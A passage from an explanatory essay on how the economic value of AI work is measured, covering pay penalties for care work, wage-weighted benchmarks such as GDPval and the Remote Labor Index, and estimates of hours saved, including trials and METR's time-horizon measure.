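A wage also leaves out benefits to third parties, which economists call positive externalities. If a therapist teaches a man to listen, his wife and children benefit too, but only he pays. A good teacher benefits her pupils' future employers and those employers' customers. *Gender Inequality, Bargaining, and Pay in Care Services in the United States* (Folbre, Gautham and Smith, 2023) cites an estimate that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5 percent with an average one raises the present value of her students' lifetime income by more than $250,000. That gain is far more than a teacher earns in a year, and she has no way to charge for it. The estimate counts only the teaching quality that test scores capture.

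Public goods are the extreme case. Everyone benefits from street lighting or clean air whether or not they pay for it, so each person has a reason to let others pay. Care is partly a public good, because everyone gains from living among people who were raised well.

England and colleagues go further and suggest that care has more diffuse benefits than other kinds of work. They call this claim speculative, and it would be hard to prove. Scientists and people who write free software also create benefits that they can't charge for. But when work harms bystanders, such as running a polluting factory, the wage overstates what the work is worth to society.

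### Bargaining power and public budgets

A worker can bargain for a share of the value she adds only if she can show how much that is. *Care work as a team sport*, an essay by the economist Nancy Folbre for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, compares care work to American football, where the defence's contribution to a win is harder to estimate than a player's contribution in baseball. Hospitals in the United States seldom bill for particular nursing services and charge patients a daily fee instead, so a nurse can't show how much revenue she brought in. Folbre and colleagues report that in 2013 about a third of workers in finance received performance pay, compared with 12 percent in education and health.

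Public schools and hospitals also have considerable power to set wages, because a teacher or nurse may have few other employers. Much of their funding comes from taxes or insurance, so pay depends on what voters and officials will approve. If a council freezes its nursery budget while other wages rise, a nursery worker's share of the national wage bill falls even though she does the same work as the year before.

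In 1967 the economist William Baumol described a further pressure on pay. Factories can raise output per worker by buying better machines, which raises their wages. A nursery can't double the number of toddlers per adult without giving worse care. To keep its staff it must match wages elsewhere, so its fees rise faster than the price of manufactured goods. If parents and taxpayers refuse to pay more, either children go without care or the staff earn less than people with similar skills. Baumol applied the argument to services in general. England and colleagues think this is too broad, because computers have made banks and shops much more productive, but they think the argument holds for care.

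### The pay penalty for care

If these mechanisms matter, care workers should earn less than people with similar skills in other jobs. England and colleagues tested this with a survey that followed young Americans from year to year. Their 2001 draft, which became a journal article in 2002, covers 10,670 people from 1982 to 1993. It counts a job as care work if the worker serves people face to face and develops their health, skills or other capabilities, as nurses, teachers, therapists and childcare workers do.

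A simple comparison of average pay would mislead if different kinds of people choose care work. The researchers therefore compared each person's pay in care jobs with the same person's pay in other jobs. In simplified form, their model is

$$\ln w_{it} = \beta C_{it} + \sum_k b_k X_{kit} + u_i + v_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $w_{it}$ is the hourly wage of person $i$ in year $t$, and $C_{it}$ is 1 if she is in a care job that year and 0 if not. The term $u_i$ absorbs everything about her that doesn't change, such as lifelong ambition, $v_t$ absorbs differences between years, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is chance. The controls, $X$, include education, experience, union membership, industry, the cognitive and physical demands of the job, and the percentage of women who do it. What is left, $\beta$, is roughly the proportional change in pay that comes with care work.

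*Who Cares*, a later review of the evidence by Hirsch and Manzella (2014), gives the study's published penalty as 5 percent for women and 6 percent for men. The study's draft had put it at 10 percent for women and 5 percent for men. Nurses, therapists and medical assistants earned a premium, while women in childcare had a large penalty. Doctors appeared to be underpaid, probably because nobody in the sample was over 35 and many of the doctors were still in training.

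In *Wages of Nurturant and Reproductive Care Workers*, Budig, Hodges and England followed the same generation to age 55 and found a larger penalty. Before any adjustment for skill, people in "nurturant care", a category close to the earlier definition, earned about 5 percent more than people outside care work, but they also had more education and more demanding jobs. When the researchers compared each person's earnings at different times and controlled for education, experience and the cognitive demands of the job, the penalty was 16 percent for women and 15 percent for men. Also controlling for the share of women in the job reduced it to 14 percent for women and 11 percent for men.

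The penalty varies greatly between occupations. Budig and colleagues found a bonus of 8 percent for women and 19 percent for men among medical workers who need both a degree and a licence, such as doctors and registered nurses. A group made up largely of teachers and professors had penalties of 19 and 23 percent. Licences limit how many people can compete for a job, so this pattern suggests that scarcity, not just the nature of the work, strongly affects pay.

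Hirsch and Manzella are more sceptical and call the earlier evidence "neither abundant nor compelling". They object to sorting jobs into care and non-care, since most jobs involve some concern for other people, so they gave every occupation a caring score based on O\*NET ratings. They then studied about 40,000 people who changed jobs within a year and found that an increase of one standard deviation in the score lowered pay by 2 percent. This suggests a modest penalty, though it isn't directly comparable with the 16 percent, because a move from engineering to nursing could raise the score by several standard deviations.

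Liepmann and Hegewisch (2025), in *Revisiting Occupational Segregation and the Valuation of Women's Work*, measured how much jobs require social skills such as negotiation and noticing how others react. In US business services between 2015 and 2024, a one-standard-deviation increase in these requirements was associated with 5.8 percent higher pay. In care services the figure was 2.3 percent, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They argue that the difference arises because care is partly a public good, so workers who do it well can't capture the benefit.

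### Do care workers accept less for work they value?

A rival explanation, which also goes back to Smith, is that people accept lower pay for pleasant work and demand more for unpleasant work. Economists call the difference a compensating differential. If care workers find helping people rewarding, part of their reward doesn't appear in the wage.

Hirsch and Manzella explain that the wage depends on the tastes of the last person hired. Suppose 100 people in a town enjoy caring and will do it for $15 an hour, while everyone else wants $18. If the town needs 80 carers, it can pay $15. If it needs 150, it has to pay everyone $18 to attract the rest. The penalty then disappears, although the first 100 like the work as much as ever.

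England and colleagues accept that altruism may explain some of the penalty but doubt that it explains all of it. They argue that every job, including science and motor racing, attracts people who like it, yet economists are especially quick to cite job satisfaction when the work resembles what women do at home. This is a fair criticism of economists, but it doesn't refute the theory, which requires only that the last person hired prefer care work. Comparing the same person's pay in different jobs can't settle the matter either, because someone who loves nursery work might well take a pay cut to do it. Folbre and colleagues add that nobody can observe such satisfaction directly, and that caring about clients also makes workers less willing to press for a raise.

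Folbre (2015), in *Informal and Formal, Unpaid and Underpaid*, notes that two studies using British data found results similar to hers but expressed scepticism about what they meant. The disagreement is more about why care pays badly than whether it does. The reason matters a good deal for judging whether carers' pay is unfair, but it matters less for scoring AI systems, because a child gets the same hour of care whether the worker accepted $15 out of love or for lack of a better offer. In either case, a score weighted by wages gives that hour less weight for reasons unrelated to the child.

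### One AI system, three scores

In a second invented example, unlike in the town, an AI system can do part of every kind of work. It can do 80 percent of the work in occupation A, which is small and well paid, 10 percent of the work in occupation B, which is large and badly paid, and 5 percent of the unpaid care.

| | Hours | Hourly wage | Share AI can do | Hours AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
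| Occupation A | 1 million | $100 | 80% | 0.8 million |
| Occupation B | 10 million | $15 | 10% | 1 million |
| Unpaid care | 10 million | none | 5% | 0.5 million |

The wage bill is $100 million for A and $150 million for B. The system can do work that accounts for $80 million of A's wages and $15 million of B's, or 38 percent of the total. It can do 1.8 million of the 11 million paid hours, or 16 percent. With unpaid care included, it can do 2.3 million of 21 million hours, or 11 percent. A developer could truthfully report any of these percentages.

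Correcting for a care penalty would hardly change the first score. If occupation B were care work with a 15 percent penalty, removing the penalty would raise the wage from $15 to about $17.65 and lower the system's score from 38 to 35 percent. Counting the unpaid care at $15 an hour lowers the score more, to 26 percent. Giving every paid hour the same weight changes the score most, because an hour in A then no longer counts as much as nearly seven hours in B.

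Weighting every hour equally also has faults. It counts an hour of surgery and an hour of filing as equally important, leaves out the years of training that make surgeons scarce, and measures benefit to patients or children no better than wages do. Each score suits a different question. The wage bill gives a rough idea of how much employers could save on labour, and paid hours show how much of employees' time the system could take over. A researcher interested in all work, paid or unpaid, needs the third score, along with a much better count of unpaid hours than the invented figures in the table.

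A single percentage of "economic value" doesn't show the choice of weights behind it, which can more than triple the result. If developers published the hours, the wage and the share of the work AI can do for each occupation, readers could choose their own weights. The three scores don't measure which kinds of work AI developers ought to automate, or whether parents would want a machine to do their share.

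## Benchmarks that price tasks by wages or payments

Benchmark designers can use prices to choose the tasks, to weight the scores, or to label the results with a sum of money. Choosing matters most, because a task that isn't in the benchmark can't affect the score, however much people pay for it. Weighting makes some of the chosen tasks count more than others. Labeling shows what the work would have cost but doesn't change the score.

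OpenAI's GDPval uses wages to choose occupations and to price tasks, but not to weight scores. The 220 tasks behind its published scores include one priced at about $13 and another at more than $4,000, and a model gets the same credit for either.

### How GDPval chooses its occupations

OpenAI announced GDPval, which is named after GDP, on 25 September 2025. Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. The largest is real estate, rental and leasing, at 13.8 percent, partly because it includes owner-occupied housing. Government is second at 11.3 percent, and health care and social assistance contributes 7.6 percent.

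The researchers assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most workers in that occupation. They estimated each occupation's wage bill from its number of workers and their mean pay, but used median pay to price tasks.

To apply the rule that an occupation must be at least 60 percent digital, the researchers had GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's older models, label each O\*NET task as digital or not. They then weighted the tasks by their ratings for frequency $F$, importance $I$ and relevance $R$, after dividing each rating by its highest value:

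$$a_j = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{F_j}{7} + \frac{I_j}{5} + \frac{R_j}{100}\right), \qquad \text{digital share} = \frac{\sum_j d_j\, a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Here $d_j$ is 1 if task $j$ is digital and 0 if not. Suppose an aide's only tasks are bathing a client, cooking for him and writing up the visit, with weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Only the write-up is digital, so the digital share is 0.7 divided by 2.4, or 29 percent, and the job doesn't qualify.

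The researchers chose the five qualifying occupations with the largest wage bills in each sector. Retail had only four, which brought the total to 44, and the people in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. Because every sector is represented, some very small occupations are included. Concierges qualify through real estate with a wage bill of $1.8 billion, and private detectives through retail with $2.4 billion. Registered nurses together earn $323 billion, about 180 times as much as concierges, but each occupation has 30 tasks in the full set of 1,320.

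Professionals with at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and a finished product such as a report or a spreadsheet. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes one in which a police firearms training coordinator has to write a report for the chief on buying new duty rifles. The paper gives an average of seven hours per task, but its table for the full set gives a mean of 8.6 hours and a median of four, and the longest task takes 605 hours. The mean price is $391 and the median is $147.

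### Aides, childcare workers and teachers

GDPval includes no home health aides, childcare workers or primary-school teachers, but wages are not the main reason.

Home health aides belong to health care and social assistance, one of the nine sectors. The paper's appendix mentions them because O\*NET lists their tasks separately from those of personal care aides, and the researchers had to combine the two lists. The smallest occupation to qualify in that sector is medical secretaries, with a wage bill of $37.9 billion. About 1.1 million workers earning $35,000 a year would match that total, and the United States has several million aides, so their wage bill is large enough. They must therefore have failed the digital test, as expected for a job that is mostly washing, dressing, lifting and feeding people.

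Most childcare workers are in the same sector, because the industrial classification treats day care as social assistance. They would fail the digital test for the same reasons as aides. Their total wages would probably be too low as well, since at $35,000 each it would take more than a million of them to match the total for medical secretaries.

Primary-school teachers are excluded at the first step because education is not one of the nine sectors. This is partly because two data sources classify schools differently. The GDP figures count a state school's output under government, which easily passes the 5 percent test. But to place occupations in sectors, Patwardhan and colleagues used a Bureau of Labor Statistics table that groups state and private schools together under education. Moving the teachers to government would probably make no difference, because they would then have to pass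 the digital test, and teaching six-year-olds involves little computer work.

Correcting the pay penalty for care work would not bring aides or childcare workers into GDPval, because too little of their work is digital and higher wages would not change that.

### The care work that GDPval includes

Several occupations close to care do qualify, including registered nurses, nurse practitioners, recreation workers, and child, family and school social workers. GPT-4o must have labelled at least 60 percent of nurses' weighted tasks as digital. The wording of the tasks may partly explain this surprisingly high share. For example, recording a patient's symptoms sounds like computer work, but the nurse has to examine the patient first.

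GDPval can include an occupation without covering the whole job. Patwardhan and colleagues leave out physical, interpersonal and tacit work, as well as tasks that require personally identifiable information or proprietary software. OpenAI's models checked whether people do each proposed task mainly on a computer, and flagged any task without reference files and a finished product. A social worker's written report on a family could pass these checks, but not her visit to the family. She also works from case files about real children, while GDPval can use only invented files.

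One nursing professional said the tasks called for "a keen ear for the physician's words" as well as clinical accuracy and professional formatting. These qualities make for good medical paperwork, and a badly written note can harm a patient, but they are a small part of what a patient would call nursing.

Transformer observed that models seemed to do worse in occupations that depend on building relationships slowly or working out what a client really wants. That pattern is suggestive, but GDPval can't test it directly because it excludes conversations with clients, so a low score for such an occupation can only reflect the documents models produce for it.

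The researchers also describe the benchmark as a small first version, with precisely specified tasks that a model attempts once, without asking questions. GPT-5 did worse when they shortened the instructions. The original abstract refers to "real-world economically valuable tasks". A later version by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues refers to "digital knowledge-work tasks", and the version that Patwardhan and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 refers to "knowledge-work tasks". The two later phrases describe the benchmark better, but the paper's title still uses the broader one.

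### What GDPval's scores mean

GDPval's headline scores come from blind comparisons of AI and human work on the 220 tasks OpenAI has released publicly. A grader takes nearly two hours on average to assess a model's work for the first time. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Graders often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues code each judgement as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if she prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with judgements $H_1$ and $H_2$, agreement is the average of

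$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

The human experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. Two graders choosing at random between the model and the human would agree 50 percent of the time, so 71 percent is closer to chance than to full agreement. An automated grader agreed with the human experts 66 percent of the time.

Disagreement between graders pulls scores towards the middle. If every comparison had a right answer and each grader found it 82 percent of the time, two graders would agree on about 70 percent of comparisons. Win rates would then range from 18 percent, for a model whose work was always worse than the expert's, to 82 percent, for one whose work was always better. Real graders are less regular: they agreed more about weaker models, and GPT-4o won only 12.5 percent of the time. Some of their disagreement may also be a matter of taste. Even so, a difference of a few points between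 two models is only weak evidence of which does better work.

At the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. In *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*, Buntz (2025) gives OpenAI's figure of 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 that December and cautions that companies report these numbers themselves. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9 percent, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3 percent, according to Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro*.

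More recent comparisons often use a different score based on the same tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives models a web browser and other tools, compares their work in pairs, and converts the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* reports scores of 1,846 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1,735 for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, on an earlier version of this test. On the usual Elo scale, that 111-point gap means graders would prefer Opus 5.5's work about 65 percent of the time. The gap doesn't show how either model compares with a human expert.

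The percentages are easy to mistake for a share of labour saved. The paper estimates the time for an expert who tries the model once, checks the result, and does the task herself if the result isn't good enough:

$$\text{expected time} = M + R + (1 - w)\,H$$

where $M$ is the model's time, $R$ the time for checking, $w$ the model's win rate and $H$ the time the expert would need alone. For GPT-5, the averages were about 4.5 minutes for $M$, 109 for $R$, 39 percent for $w$ and 404 minutes for $H$. The expected time is 360 minutes, a saving of about 11 percent. With a win rate of 84.9 percent and the same times, the expert would work about 2.3 times faster than she would alone.

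This estimate leaves out the cost of serious mistakes that the expert fails to notice. When other experts reviewed tasks on which GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29 percent of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3 percent that were "catastrophic", a category that includes a wrong diagnosis or advice that would injure someone. GDPval scores every loss as zero, whether the model's work was dangerous or only weaker than the human's.

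### Prices that clients paid

SWE-Lancer, the freelance software benchmark that OpenAI built before GDPval, weights each job by its price. A model earns the payout for each job it completes, so building a $5,000 feature counts as much as fixing a hundred $50 bugs. The question in the paper's title is whether AI models can earn $1 million this way.

A payout is better evidence of demand than estimated hours times a median wage, but only work advertised on a freelance platform can have one. SWE-Lancer also covers only software.

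Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, extended this approach to other kinds of remote work. They hired freelancers, mostly through Upwork, to provide past projects. The final set has 240 projects, including game development, product design, architecture and data analysis. Each contains the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's delivered work. The freelancers also reported each project's duration and cost. The means were 28.9 hours and $633, and the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

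An evaluator compares the AI system's work with the freelancer's and decides whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects for which the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. The researchers also calculate dollars earned, which weights each completed project by its cost, and a measure they call autoflation. Autoflation is the percentage by which the cost of the whole set falls if the client chooses the cheapest acceptable option each time:

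$$\text{autoflation} = 1 - \frac{\sum \min(\text{human cost},\ \text{AI cost})}{\sum \text{human cost}}$$

If an AI system fails a project, its cost for that project is treated as infinite, so the client pays the human. If ten projects cost $200 each and the system completes one of them for $10, the total falls from $2,000 to $1,810, which is an autoflation of 9.5 percent.

The best system in the 2025 paper had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or about six of the 230 projects used for scoring. Today's systems are much stronger, so this result is weak evidence of what they could do.

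The Remote Labor Index covers more varied work than GDPval, but it leaves out care for much the same reasons. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, such as local photography, and projects that require interaction with people. Online tutoring would therefore not qualify, even though it is paid remote work.

### Why one test gave 48 percent and the other 2.5

The two papers were published within weeks of each other, and their best results were 47.6 percent on GDPval and 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index. A reader who saw only the GDPval result might expect AI to take over half of office work immediately, while the Remote Labor Index result alone might suggest that remote workers' jobs were safe.

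The kind of work tested explains much of the gap, since a model that could write a competent memo in 2025 might still be unable to produce a usable 3D animation. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as common to many professions, such as writing, searching the web and administration. They argue that earlier tests concentrated on software, research and writing, where models were already fairly good, and they deliberately included much more design, audio and video in their own benchmark.

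Task length also affects scores. The median project on the Remote Labor Index takes nearly three times as long as the median GDPval task, and an evaluator judges the whole project. A system with an independent 90 percent chance of getting each part of a ten-part job right completes the whole job only 35 percent of the time. Within GDPval, win rates fell as tasks got longer.

Lack of information is a less likely explanation. The freelancers supplied the brief and the files they had worked from, so the systems had what they needed, much as they do in GDPval.

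GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also apply different standards. A GDPval grader may prefer a model's document in a close contest without thinking it fit to send, while the Remote Labor Index requires work that a client would accept as the finished job. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed more than 94 percent of the time. GDPval's rate was 71 percent, but agreement is easier to reach when nearly every project fails, as in the Remote Labor Index. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5 percent of projects would agree about 95 percent of the time.

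The two results are compatible. In 2025, AI systems could often write a document that a professional would rate as highly as a colleague's, but could rarely complete a whole freelance commission without help. The freelance result was the better guide to how many people an employer could do without, and GDPval was the better guide to whether her staff might find the tools useful.

### GDPx and expected revenue

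SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, published GDPx on 2 November 2026. According to its subtitle, GDPx measures AI models "Across the Most Valuable Domains". Its eleven fields include chip design, biology, cybersecurity, quantitative trading, law, finance and software. Two others, alignment and self-improving AI, are areas of AI research.

According to Under30CEO, a business website, SemiAnalysis left government, real estate and insurance out of GDPx because it expects early AI revenue to come from fields where the most capable models pay off fastest. Despite its name, GDPx therefore lacks the two largest of the nine sectors that GDPval took from the GDP figures. It selects work by what AI companies may soon earn, whereas GDPval selects it by what workers earn now. Neither criterion favours work in a nursery, but expected revenue is narrower because it also excludes well-paid work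 in fields that AI companies don't expect to sell to soon.

SemiAnalysis objects that GDPval gives models every detail they need, when finding those details is a large part of a real job. In one GDPx task, a fund is buying about 62 percent of a snack company for $880 million, and the AI system has to search about 2,000 files for the relevant facts. The default time limit is eight hours.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 12 percent. Tamindir's Turkish report *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* gives 10.9 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 9.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. These are the strongest models of late 2026, so their low scores are good evidence that long assignments with scattered information are still hard for them.

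It is weaker evidence about which model is best. Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*, a French guide to the results, explains that the overall score averages three attempts and gives the eleven fields equal weight. Tamindir reports that safety filters lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and that Astra comes first if those three fields are left out. The tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies. Such firms know where models fail, but they also gain business when a test suggests that models need more training.

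### Prices as weights and labels

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, collected 94 tasks from seven companies that use AI systems in their main business. They price each task at what it would cost to employ people to do it:

$$\text{value} = \text{hourly rate} \times \text{benefit multiplier} \times \text{hours}$$

The multiplier adds the cost of benefits such as health insurance and pensions, and is 1.3 for the United States and 1.45 for China. An AI model first estimates which professionals a task needs and for how long, and then people who work in the field correct the estimate. Experts cut the software tasks from 2,458 hours to 946 because a developer could reuse code from one task in another. They raised a group of clinical-trial tasks from 86 hours to 132. After these corrections, the whole set came to 2,420 hours and $154,000 to $231,000, compared with $217,000 to $326,000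 without them.

AlphaEval's main score doesn't use these prices and gives its six fields equal weight. Human resources therefore makes up a sixth of the score but only about 1 percent of the dollar value, while software makes up about 40 percent of the value. As a result, two systems can rank differently by score and by dollar value. Claude Opus 4.6, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, scored 53.45 out of 100, and Gemini 3 Pro, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, scored 50.78. But Gemini 3 Pro's work was worth slightly more ($89,000 to $133,000, against $86,000 to $129,000) because it did better in software and finance.

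The low value assigned to human resources reflects only the cost of labour. In one task, the AI system chooses six of 24 applicants for an internship. An expert estimated that a recruiter reads about 20 résumés an hour, so the task is priced at a little over an hour of a recruiter's pay. The decision may matter far more than that to the applicants, but the price doesn't include its value to them.

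The totals also rest on the generous assumption that work is worth money in proportion to its score. Lu and colleagues multiply each field's score by its value, so a system that scores 60 on a set of reports gets credit for 60 percent of what the reports cost. A client might pay nothing for 60 percent of a report. The Remote Labor Index gives no credit for unacceptable work, which is closer to how people buy things.

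*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) prices individual office tasks, such as editing documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Baidu collected 1,715 task suggestions from office workers and kept 100. They timed people doing each task without AI and recorded a price for it, using the worker's own figure where there was one and expert estimates otherwise. The average task took 2.32 hours and cost $6.86. The best AI model tested scored 17.91, compared with 27.79 for people. When the researchers weighted the tasks by value, the model with the best average score did not necessarily rank first. They scored the work with code and removed any requirement too subjective to check reliably, so the benchmark leaves out some of what an office manager would look for.

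The average prices imply very different hourly rates:

| Benchmark | How the designers chose the work | Source of the price | Is the main score weighted by price? | Average price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Sector's share of GDP, then wage bill of mostly digital occupations | Median wage times estimated hours | No | $45 |
| Remote Labor Index | Categories of freelance work | Cost reported by the freelancer | No, but dollars earned is reported separately | $22 |
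| AlphaEval | Needs of seven companies | Wage and benefits times estimated hours | No, but value is reported separately | $64 to $95 |
| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | Suggestions from office workers | Worker's price or expert estimate | No, but weighted results are reported separately | $3 |

The hourly rates differ partly because the benchmarks price different kinds of work. GDPval's tasks come from experienced American professionals, while OmegaUse-OfficeVal's are the sort that a Chinese office might give to an intern. AlphaEval's rate is also the only one that includes benefits. But much of the difference reflects where the workers live and who estimated the hours. At GDPval's hourly rate, the average OmegaUse-OfficeVal task would cost about $105 instead of $7, even though AI models would do it no better.

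## Trials, usage logs and surveys: counting hours saved

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test work that an AI system does on its own. Employers more often give AI to their staff as a tool and count the benefit in hours saved. To turn those hours into an economic figure, researchers multiply each task's share of the wage bill by the proportion of time that AI saves on it, then add up the results:

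$$\text{saving} = \sum_i b_i\, r_i, \qquad r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{time with AI}}{\text{time without AI}}$$

Here $b_i$ is the share of the wage bill that goes on task $i$. Suppose a law firm spends $1 million a year on wages:

| Task | Share of wage bill | Time saved | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Answering email | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Meeting clients | 50% | none | 0% |
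| Total | 100% | | 20% |

The firm can now do the same work with $200,000 less labour. It saves that money only if it cuts staff or hours. Otherwise the benefit depends on what its lawyers do with the freed time.

Payroll statistics supply the wages, but $r_i$ is much harder to find. No one can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI, so researchers have to estimate how long the work would have taken without it.

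### Letting a model guess

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used the company's AI model, Claude, to read 100,000 Claude.ai conversations and estimate how long each task would take a competent professional without AI and how long the user spent on it with Claude. By these estimates, the average task would take 1.4 hours and cost $55 in wages without AI, and Claude cut the time by about 80 percent. At the extreme, Claude estimated that users took 11 minutes to develop a curriculum that would take a teacher 4.5 hours.

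Anthropic then weighted each task by its share of the working week, which Claude also estimated, and by the occupation's share of the US wage bill. It assumed no saving on tasks that didn't appear in the conversations. Anthropic estimated that universal adoption of the models of 2025 over ten years would raise US labour productivity by 1.8 percent a year, or about 20 percent over the decade. Software developers accounted for 19 percent of the gain.

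Anthropic's calculation uses the logarithm of the speed-up, while the law firm's uses the proportion of time saved, and the results differ greatly when savings are large. If a task makes up a tenth of the wage bill and AI makes it five times faster, the law firm's method gives a saving of 8 percent of all labour, enough for about 9 percent more output with the same mix of work. Anthropic's method gives about 17 percent more output. That figure is right if the firm keeps spending a tenth of its time on the task and can use five times as much of the result, but it is too high for a firm that needs only a limited number of contracts.

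Claude's guesses contain some information. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, its ranking of the tasks by length had a correlation of 0.44 with the true ranking, where 1 would be perfect. The developers' own estimates scored 0.50, but the developers knew the project, while Claude saw only a title and a description. Anthropic had no recorded times for the conversations and couldn't see any checking or correction that users did afterwards.

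A more accurate guess still wouldn't show what the user would have done without Claude. A teacher who gets a curriculum in 11 minutes might otherwise have adapted last year's in half an hour. She would then have saved 19 minutes instead of over four hours. Epoch AI, a research institute, ran into this problem when it used language models to estimate how much unassisted effort the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex would have taken. By those estimates, 8 percent of the days they worked in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours of effort. Epoch AI treats such figures as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, tried Anthropic's method on seven of its own staff and got speed-ups of 1.5 to 13 times, which it called a soft upper bound.

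Anthropic has since lowered its productivity forecast. Anthropic (2026) introduced new measures of how people use Claude, including how often it succeeds. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Claude succeeded less often on more complex work, and that accounting for failures cut the forecast roughly in half. Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity* puts the new forecast at about 1.0 percentage point a year.

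In a further report that March, Anthropic (2026) found that the average Claude.ai conversation involved slightly lower-paid work than before. According to PPC Land, the report measures a task's economic value by the average hourly wage of the occupations involved, which fell from $49.30 in January 2025 to $47.90 in February 2026. Anthropic attributes the fall mainly to simple questions about things like sport and the weather. Personal use also rose, from 35 to 42 percent. The measure falls when more people use Claude for things that nobody is well paid to do, so the drop doesn't mean that anyone benefited less.

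### Trials with a coin flip

A randomised trial compares work done with and without AI instead of relying on a guess. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers described each task before a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's early-2025 models.

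The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

The 19 percent figure is out of date, since models are now far stronger, and it came from an unusual setting. The developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects had strict standards, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. Their misjudgement of their own speed is harder to attribute to old models. A company that asks its staff how much time AI saves them relies on the same kind of judgement.

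METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and they took 18 percent less time with AI. The new recruits took 4 percent less. Neither result is clearly different from no effect, and METR (2026) considers the data unreliable because the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI were the most likely to be missing. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably also discouraged people from joining. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR therefore thinks the true saving is probably larger.

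Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran. Both problems will probably get worse as AI improves, so such trials may become less informative as the savings grow.

METR has also surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI changed the speed of their work and, separately, its value. *METR's latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026), a news brief, reports median estimates of three times the speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value. One possible reason, according to METR (2026), is that people use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing without it. Suppose a developer uses AI to build a chart in ten minutes that would have taken a day by hand, and nobody would have paid a day's wages for it. The hours-saved formula would still value the time saved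 at nearly a day's wages. The survey answers are also self-reported, and METR's *Featured Research* says there are reasons to doubt the size of the gains.

### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure also uses human hours, but it doesn't count savings. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person takes. METR estimates how long people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve:

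$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \Lambda\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

$\Lambda$ is the logistic function again, $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracketed term is zero, so the chance of success is one half.

METR's horizon measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A horizon of four hours doesn't mean that the model runs for four hours or saves anyone four hours. The horizon also doesn't measure what a task is worth. Repairing a hospital's payroll system and solving a useless puzzle count the same if each takes a skilled person an hour. This avoids the problems of using wages to measure worth, but the horizon can't be converted into an economic benefit without some other measure of value.

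METR also warned in May 2026, on its tracking page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached a horizon of at least that length.

### From code to software that people use

Records of finished work measure output without relying on estimated or timed hours. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, up to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180 percent more commits, which are saved sets of changes. But they worked on only 50 percent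 more projects and published 30 percent more releases, the packaged versions that people can install.

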